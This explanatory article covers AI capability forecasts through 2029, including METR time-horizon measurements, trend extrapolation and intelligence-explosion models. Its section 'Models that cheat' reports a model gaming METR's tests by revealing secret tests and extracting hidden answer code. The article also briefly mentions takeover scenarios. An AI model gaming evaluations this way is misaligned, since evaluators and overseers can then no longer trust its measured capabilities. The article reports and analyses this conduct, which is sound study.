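# Forecasting AI capabilities three years ahead: trends, rapid take-off and governance

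## What a three-year AI forecast claims

An AI capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some later date, with a probability or a range attached. Research groups, AI companies and many bloggers publish such forecasts. Forecasts for the next three years, from December 2026 to the end of 2029, range from a near-halt in progress to machines that outperform human experts at almost everything. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from people predicting dates for different events or using different statistics to summarize the same belief.

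### Forecasts, scenarios and conditions

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, often given without a probability. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), wrote five for officials to test policies against. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. The office calls its scenarios "not predictions" and did not assess how likely they are. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four broad classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judged all four plausible and assigned no probabilities.

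So nobody will be able to judge either document right or wrong in 2030 the way they could judge a forecast. A reader who gives each of five scenarios a 20% probability is making their own forecast.

Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated assumption holds. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional forecast also has to allow for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, and gives the milestone a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A forecaster who reports 60% assuming no slowdown may therefore hold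 the same beliefs as one who reports 45% with no conditions.

Conditions also change what counts as a mistake. If governments halted the work in early 2027 and the milestone failed to arrive, the conditional forecast would be untested rather than wrong. The Government Office for Science deliberately sets a condition of this sort in its scenarios, which assume no policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can add their own and see what changes.

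### Medians, modes and ranges

Arrival dates make for lopsided forecasts, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late, or never. Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 32% |
| 2029 | 16% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 28% | 88% |
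| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls early in 2030. The middle 80% of the probability runs from the end of 2027 to some time after 2040. Newspapers could therefore accurately report either that this forecaster expects the milestone in 2028 or that the forecaster thinks it more likely than not to come after the 2020s.

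Real forecasts can be more lopsided than that. When the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was five years earlier, in mid-2027, and his 90th percentile was 2085.

News coverage has confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The median date of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028 before publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". When the group later published a new model with longer timelines, several newspapers measured the change in his view by comparing the old mode with a different kind of figure. The group's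 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares his medians instead. They moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller shift than counting from 2027 would suggest.

### What the date is a date of

The easiest thing to forecast is a score on a fixed test, or a measure built from such tests, like the time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time). Anyone can check the forecast when the date comes. But a test only approximates useful work, and a system can score very well while still failing at the job the test was meant to represent.

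Forecasters who want something closer to the real stakes define milestones. The AI Futures Project has a ladder of them, and other writers have borrowed its terms:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.
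- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.
- An artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definition compares a SAR with people who have no AI to help them, so a company could pass the milestone and still find that its researchers add something when they work alongside the machines. In 2025 the group described a SAR in stronger terms, as making all human researchers obsolete.

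Economic effects need a separate forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project made a crude one by extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this some weight but conceded that growth in every previous fast-growing technology sector has flattened out. Even a correct forecast of capability would leave the economic effects uncertain. Two of the British scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", share a single capability trajectory, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, labour markets adapt and the economy booms, while in the other, employers stop using people for most tasks and much of the profit goes overseas.

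The point of no return is the date after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that this is the date people worried about AI should care about, and that it could come years before any AI visibly runs anything. In one of his examples, persuasion tools using quite weak AI damage public debate so badly that no government or company will take the danger seriously. It may then already be too late, even though nothing dramatic has happened. The idea is useful, but "too late" depends on what one counts as possible. It may be too late for any new law to help well before it is too late for an emergency shutdown to work.

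People can easily seem to disagree about AI timelines when they are forecasting different events. Someone who says 2028 and means a SAR may hold the same views about AI as someone who says 2035 and means mass unemployment among office workers. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics that gave a median of either 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. The project's own history of Kokotajlo's medians also mixes definitions. The November 2020 median of 2030 rests on a remark about the point of no return, while the November 2023 median of 2027 comes from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Some of the apparent three-year change in Kokotajlo's view may therefore come from the difference between the two events.

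OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes strong progress towards an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company means a system that works under human supervision, so its target is a weaker claim than a forecast of a SAR, though the two sound alike.

Some forecasts disagree even when they cover the same event and year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's definition of the SAR milestone and puts the probability that it arrives in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". The group thinks arrival that year is likely, so the gap between them is modest.

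### What makes AI better

Most of these dates rest on some view about inputs. Computation, or compute, is the arithmetic used to train and run a model. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into ability, and researchers, increasingly with AI help, find better ones. Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010 the training data for leading models has grown 2.6-fold a year, the number of adjustable values inside a model 2.4-fold, and training compute more than fourfold. Fourfold annual growth compounds to a factor of 64 over three years. Models have improved fairly predictably as these quantities rose, a regularity known as scaling laws, but the OECD paper describes it as a pattern in past data that could weaken.

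Forecasters use effective compute to measure progress in hardware and ideas on one scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", a term Anthropic has used for innovations in algorithms and model design. If a company quadruples its training compute in a year and also finds methods that get twice as much out of each operation, its effective compute rises eightfold. That is three doublings, two from hardware and one from ideas. If AI tools then double the pace of discovery, ideas contribute two doublings a year instead of one. The total rises from three doublings to four, so overall progress is a third faster.

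Researchers need compute to test their ideas, as Cotra points out, so compute affects AI progress both directly and through the rate of discovery. A company with ten times the research labour and the same machines should therefore not expect ten times the discoveries. Data is harder to account for. The AI Futures Project assumed in its 2025 model that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland moved his own forecast dates later partly because he was not sure that it would.

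### December 2026 and the window to 2029

The best AI systems of December 2026 can do original science but are still unreliable at some ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing, the company's newest models settled two open questions about black holes, produced complete, working designs for three electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and Williams, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) documents patchier results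 in routine research by the company's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). According to Udinmwen, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), these agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

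Accounts of 2030 can age quickly against this. In the OECD's "Progress Slows" class, AI in 2030 handles well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days. OpenAI says it already had a system in September 2026 that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On that one measure, the slow version of 2030 arrived more than three years early. (The OECD classes also cover robots and social skills, where the comparison may come out differently.)

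Three years is a useful period to forecast, partly because it spans several generations of models. Anthropic launched the first model in its current line in June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By early November, the line had reached version 5.2. Three years is also about as long as a major law takes to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between. A government that starts drafting now should therefore anticipate the AI of 2029, and much of the argument over forecasts is about whether anyone can. Errors in estimated growth rates do compound less over three years than over longer periods. Someone who expects compute to grow fourfold each year when it actually grows threefold will overestimate it by a factor of about 2.4 after three years, and almost 18 after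 ten.

Forecasters take four main positions on the next three years. Some extrapolate the growth measured in recent years, though they still have to choose which curve to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Others expect AI to speed up its own development, and many of them moved their predicted dates closer after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. A more sceptical group expects shortages of chips, energy or data to slow progress, or expects AI's effects to come more slowly because firms and public bodies take years to change how they work. A fourth group treats governance as decisive, arguing that a law, a treaty or an agreement among the companies could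 shift the dates by more than anything in the forecasters' models.

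## The case for extending the trend

Extrapolators measure the capabilities of the best AI systems over several years, fit a curve, and extend it. They don't need a theory of where the next improvement will come from. Their main argument is that the curve has held through large changes in how companies build AI. In 2019 developers trained language models simply to predict text. By 2025 the leading systems were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Companies also train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program can check. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, fitted one exponential trend to that whole period in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the best AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months.

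At any point in those six years, a sceptic could have said that the current method was reaching its limits. Some methods probably were, but companies found others and the line on the chart kept rising. Extrapolators therefore think that anyone who predicts a break in the trend should explain why the new obstacle is different from the earlier ones. Some forecasters expect that obstacle to be a shortage of chips, power or data.

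Proponents also argue that extending trends has been more accurate than expert intuition. In January 2026 the best measured model could manage tasks of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecasts "much too conservative". Extending the growth rate measured since 2023, without any judgment, would have given her a little over 40 hours. This is only one forecast, but Cotra studies AI progress for a living, and she still adjusted too little, though in the right direction.

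### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might involve writing a single function, while the longest take a skilled person more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

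METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and records the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, there are no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

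Next, the AI attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, with software tools to work with. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β).

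METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which give the model an 80% chance of completing a task of about 70 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one of 120 hours. So raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the tasks the model can complete by a factor of ten. The usual factor in the 2025 paper was about five.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The person in the comparison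 is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an engineer who already knew the code would often be quicker.

### What the ECI adds

A time horizon depends on one collection of mostly software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. This method uses data on which models passed which tests to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI can then compare models that took different tests, provided results from enough other models link those tests, and can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy.

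Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, but it isn't obvious what those 20 points let a company do. A move from one-hour tasks to five-hour tasks is much easier to picture. For extrapolation, the ECI is most useful as a check on the time horizon trend. If that trend had sped up only because of some quirk in METR's tasks, an index built from other tests would probably not have sped up at around the same time.

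### One trend, several doubling times

Even METR's own data give very different rates of growth, depending on when the fit begins and which tasks are in the suite:

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 onwards match partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. For 2023 onwards, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new suite and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure. Its live chart shows a doubling time of 105 days for 2024 to 2026.

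If growth has sped up, an extrapolator also needs to know whether it is still speeding up. To find out, Epoch AI tested eight curves in April 2026 on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The simplest curve was a single straight line, which for the logarithm of the time horizon means steady exponential growth. Others had a break or bent upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

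Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, compared the curve's predictions with the results from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process to the end of the data. It also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

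On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line performed best only on WeirdML, for which Epoch AI had just a year of data from before reasoning models.

This suggests that AI moved onto a steeper line around 2024, which is a weaker claim than saying that growth keeps accelerating. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test also cannot do much to distinguish curves that differ enormously after 36 months. The evidence of acceleration comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

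### Thirty-six months from March 2026

Suppose that the best AI had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. That was roughly the frontier at the time, and METR calls anything above it unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Thirty-six months is about 1,095 days, so the horizon in March 2029 is 16 hours multiplied by 2 to the power of (1,095 ÷ doubling time in days). With 167 working hours to the month and 2,000 to the year, the results are:

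| Period fitted | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Horizon in March 2029 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 5.6 | about 760 hours | about five months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 8.4 | about 5,300 hours | about two and a half years |
| 2024 to 2026 | 105 days | 10.4 | about 22,000 hours | about eleven years |

The choice of fitting period affects the projections more than the starting point does. The longest projection is 29 times the shortest. If the true figure for March 2026 was 8 hours or 32, every result would only halve or double, which would move the date of any milestone by one doubling time. The 89-day doubling time that METR reported in January would give 84,000 hours, or 42 working years.

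Which period is the better guide depends on why growth sped up. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, companies began using more computation when models answer questions and did more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning. If these changes were a single scale-up that will soon end, the fast rate should not last. One year of doubling every 105 days followed by two years of doubling every 196 days would produce a horizon of about 2,300 hours, or 14 working months. If companies keep finding changes of that size, the recent rate is the better guide. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* favors the recent rate, and its median forecast is that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028.

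Even the slow version predicts continued progress. In 2025, METR's original paper extended the long-run trend and predicted that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. Extending the same slow rate from 16 hours in March 2026 puts month-long tasks around the beginning of 2028. This is two years earlier than the paper predicted because growth in between was faster than the long-run average.

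The meaning of an eleven-year horizon is much less clear. A January note on the 2025 paper's limitations, written by one of its main authors (METR, 2026), points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. According to the note, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would do three years of work with a manager's normal feedback or without any, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. The 22,000 hours in the table shows that the fast trend soon exceeds anything METR can measure, not that AI will carry out eleven-year projects.

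METR published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update added tasks that are more open-ended and much longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is close to the fastest in the table.

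The level is less impressive than the growth rate. Starting from 16 hours in March, the 105-day rate would have reached about 80 hours by late November, the 131-day rate about 60, and the 196-day rate about 40, which is one working week. But the 16 hours was measured on the old tasks and the working week on the new ones, so comparing them can't show which rate is right. A wrong starting point can easily hide a difference in growth rates over eight months, but not over 36.

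### Few long tasks

The latest points on the chart rest on very little data, as its critics say. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

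With so few tasks, small choices about which ones to include have large effects on the estimate. METR reported in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to just over seven. High scores on a handful of public machine-learning tasks explained nearly all of the difference. *How to game the METR plot* had warned that a company could inflate its score by training on problems similar to METR's, perhaps without meaning to, because in 2025 only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours and their topics were public. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the model is just good at that type of problem.

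Better results can also lower the time horizon estimated from the fitted curve. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

Extrapolators reply that their forecasts depend far more on the slope of the trend than on the height of any one point. The measured horizons run from around a second, for GPT-2 in 2019, to many hours. According to METR's January note, whether GPT-2's true figure was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic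 error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

This argument is a good defence of the long-run rate but a weaker one of the recent rates. An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope, but one that grows with the length of the task does. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would have finished them faster. The January note reports a related concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. The times for most of the long tasks are only estimates, so if they are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

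Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution about the recent rates. Using results for 26 AI systems, they compared how hard each task was for AI with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes. A growth rate fitted from 2023 onwards includes that period and may overstate future growth. The two statisticians do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

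### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are well specified and a program can score them, but most jobs are less clear and harder to grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the research flawed, and its first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR concedes much of this. Its 2025 paper found that AI did much worse on "messier" tasks, and later work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

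The November update tested judgment directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and long-time sceptic of rapid AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

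If the gap between benchmark performance and real work is fixed, it only delays the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by 22 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels, which is consistent with a fixed gap. Even with a gap this large, the forecasts for 2029 would be roughly the same as the unadjusted forecasts for 2027.

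Naam thinks the gap is widening. He reports that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep lengthening and the benchmark would be a poor guide to 2029. But he has only four months of data from one company, and the benchmark side of his comparison is itself an extrapolation from the ECI. Critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks with him. If a quarter of the jobs that staff give an AI can't be done by anyone, no model will ever reach 80%.

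The case for extending the trend is strongest for work that is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that AI agents inside the leading companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker on projects that needed strategic judgment. Forecasters can reasonably extend the trend for easily verified work, but there is no comparable data series yet for work that needs strategic judgment, so assuming that it will follow the same trend is a guess.

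### Models that cheat

In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not produce a usable number because the model kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup.

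The result depended on how METR treated those attempts. METR (2026) reported a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) when it counted them as failures, which is its standard practice. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 20 months if the time horizon doubled every 131 days.

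None of the three ways of handling cheating attempts is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the resulting figures robust.

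The evaluator judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to assess one model, but a model whose capability was estimated using the trend can't also serve as evidence that the trend has continued.

Extrapolators can answer that the standard rule is at least consistent and errs on the low side. The rule would also have shown capabilities declining slightly, from 16 hours in March to 11.3 in June, which few people who used the models would believe. The ECI offers some protection because a loophole in one benchmark has less effect on an index built from many, but it offers less if models learn to look for loopholes in all of them.

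## The case that AI will speed up its own development

Extending a trend works only while the process behind it stays much the same. For most of the period on METR's chart, people did the research that improved AI, and companies added researchers at a fairly steady rate. If AI does that research instead, every improvement in AI also adds to the supply of researchers. The AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, all think this could produce a take-off well before the end of 2029. Tom Davidson, who built one of the main models of the process, thinks a take-off might or might not happen.

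### From Good's argument to a model

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one and leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument establishes a feedback loop but not its speed, because the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might take longer to design than the second did.

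Later writers tried to supply numbers. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes Good and argues that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, into a year or less. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson, a senior fellow at the research nonprofit Forethought, guesses that the top human researchers behind the biggest advances number only in the "double digits". A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies.

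Copying makes the loop easier to start than in Good's version. A company can get more research labour by running more copies of the machine it has, without inventing a cleverer one. If better software halves the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many.

### The feedback equation

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it advances. Charles Jones developed an early version in the 1990s to explain why economic growth had stayed level while the number of researchers kept rising. For AI, let A be the quality of the software, meaning how much capability a company gets from each unit of compute, and let L be the research labour that goes into improving it. Then:

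growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes once researchers have found the easy ones. While people do the work, L grows as fast as companies can hire, and A settles into steady exponential growth at λ/β times that rate, much like the trends that extrapolators fit. If λ/β is 1.2 and the workforce doubles every two years, software doubles 1.2 times every two years.

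Now suppose that AI supplies the labour, so that L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The path of growth depends on the sign of λ − β. If it is negative, AI adds researchers too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows. If it is zero, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. If it is positive, growth accelerates. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, would take in each case.

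| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.23 times the last | about 30 times the first |
| 0 | the same as the last | 10 times the first |
| 0.3 | 0.81 times the last | about 4.7 times the first |

A feedback loop is therefore not enough for a take-off, which people on both sides often miss. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, each doubling of inputs must also take less time than the one before, even though it requires adding twice as much.

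In the accelerating case, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.3, so each doubling of A takes 1 / 2^0.3, or about 0.81, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.2 and the third 2.6. The sum of this infinite series is finite, at 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times the first term. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into about 21 months, at which point A would be infinite.

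The equation stops applying at some level of A, because nothing real can become infinite. A given set of chips can do only so many operations a second, a given body of data contains only so much to learn, and every task needs some minimum amount of computation, however good the method. These limits affect how far a take-off goes much more than when it happens. With a first doubling of four months, for example, software would become a million times better about ten days before the date on which the equation reaches infinity.

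Training time would limit the loop sooner. After a gain of about 100-fold, the next doubling in this example takes one month. If a new model takes a month or more to train, the loop can't keep accelerating past that point. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* treats this as one of two main obstacles, along with the fixed amount of compute for experiments. It concludes that both would slow progress but not necessarily prevent a take-off, because better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. A company could plausibly get round the training limit by using those savings to finish each run sooner instead of training a larger model, but it would give up some capability each time.

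### Is λ/β above one?

The difference λ − β is positive exactly when the ratio λ/β is greater than one. Researchers can estimate this ratio by comparing how fast research effort in a field of software has historically grown with how fast the software improved. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, estimated it at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision. For AI software, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

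If λ is 1, a ratio of 1.4 gives roughly the accelerating case in the table. A ratio of 1.2 gives a gentler acceleration, in which all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first, and a ratio of 0.8 gives no acceleration. The best estimates slightly favour a take-off, but they come from a period when people did the research and compute for experiments was also growing. Nobody has measured the ratio with compute fixed and AI doing the research.

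Davidson and Houlden's model has two other main parameters: how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and the initial speed-up, which is the jump in the pace of software progress on the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. They estimated that this jump would take progress to between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They based this on surveys of AI researchers, a tally of specific things that such AI could do better, and a simple production function. Allowing for uncertainty in all three parameters, they estimated a 60% chance that a take-off would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

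The initial speed-up matters even if λ/β is below one. Research that starts eight times faster and gradually slows to its old pace could still produce several years' worth of extra progress along the way. A person can therefore reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect AI to advance unusually fast for a couple of years.

### Davidson after the METR report

METR's November report on Anthropic shifted Davidson's (2026) views, but he thinks many readers confused two lessons from it. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, he calls the evidence for the first strong and for the second moderate. He reaches this view by dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

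In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. METR's findings imply that quality-adjusted research labour grew very fast while Anthropic's models gained only about two years' worth of progress on the capability index. Davidson had expected a gain of that size to add much less labour, so he now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed.

The second stage is the step from labour to total research effort, which also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute was not growing any faster. This is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It is little evidence for or against the view Davidson considers more plausible, that compute limits progress to several times today's pace, because nobody has yet come near such a limit. Some algorithms may also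 work only at a larger scale of training, in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips could never discover them.

The third stage leads from research effort back to capability. METR thinks that something other than AI helped to speed up progress in late 2025. If so, a given amount of effort produced more progress than Davidson had assumed, and this stage is a bit stronger too. As Davidson argues, anyone who accepts that progress has become faster must raise their estimate of at least one of the stages, unless hiring or the growth of compute for experiments also sped up a lot.

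Davidson concludes that the evidence "could still go either way", and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He was slightly bolder in the first version of the piece, six days earlier. There he wrote that the doubling rules out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, and that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without continued acceleration. In the later version, he says only that the doubling counts against the most extreme of those views, and that progress would become much faster.

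### Cotra: from doubled progress to tenfold labour

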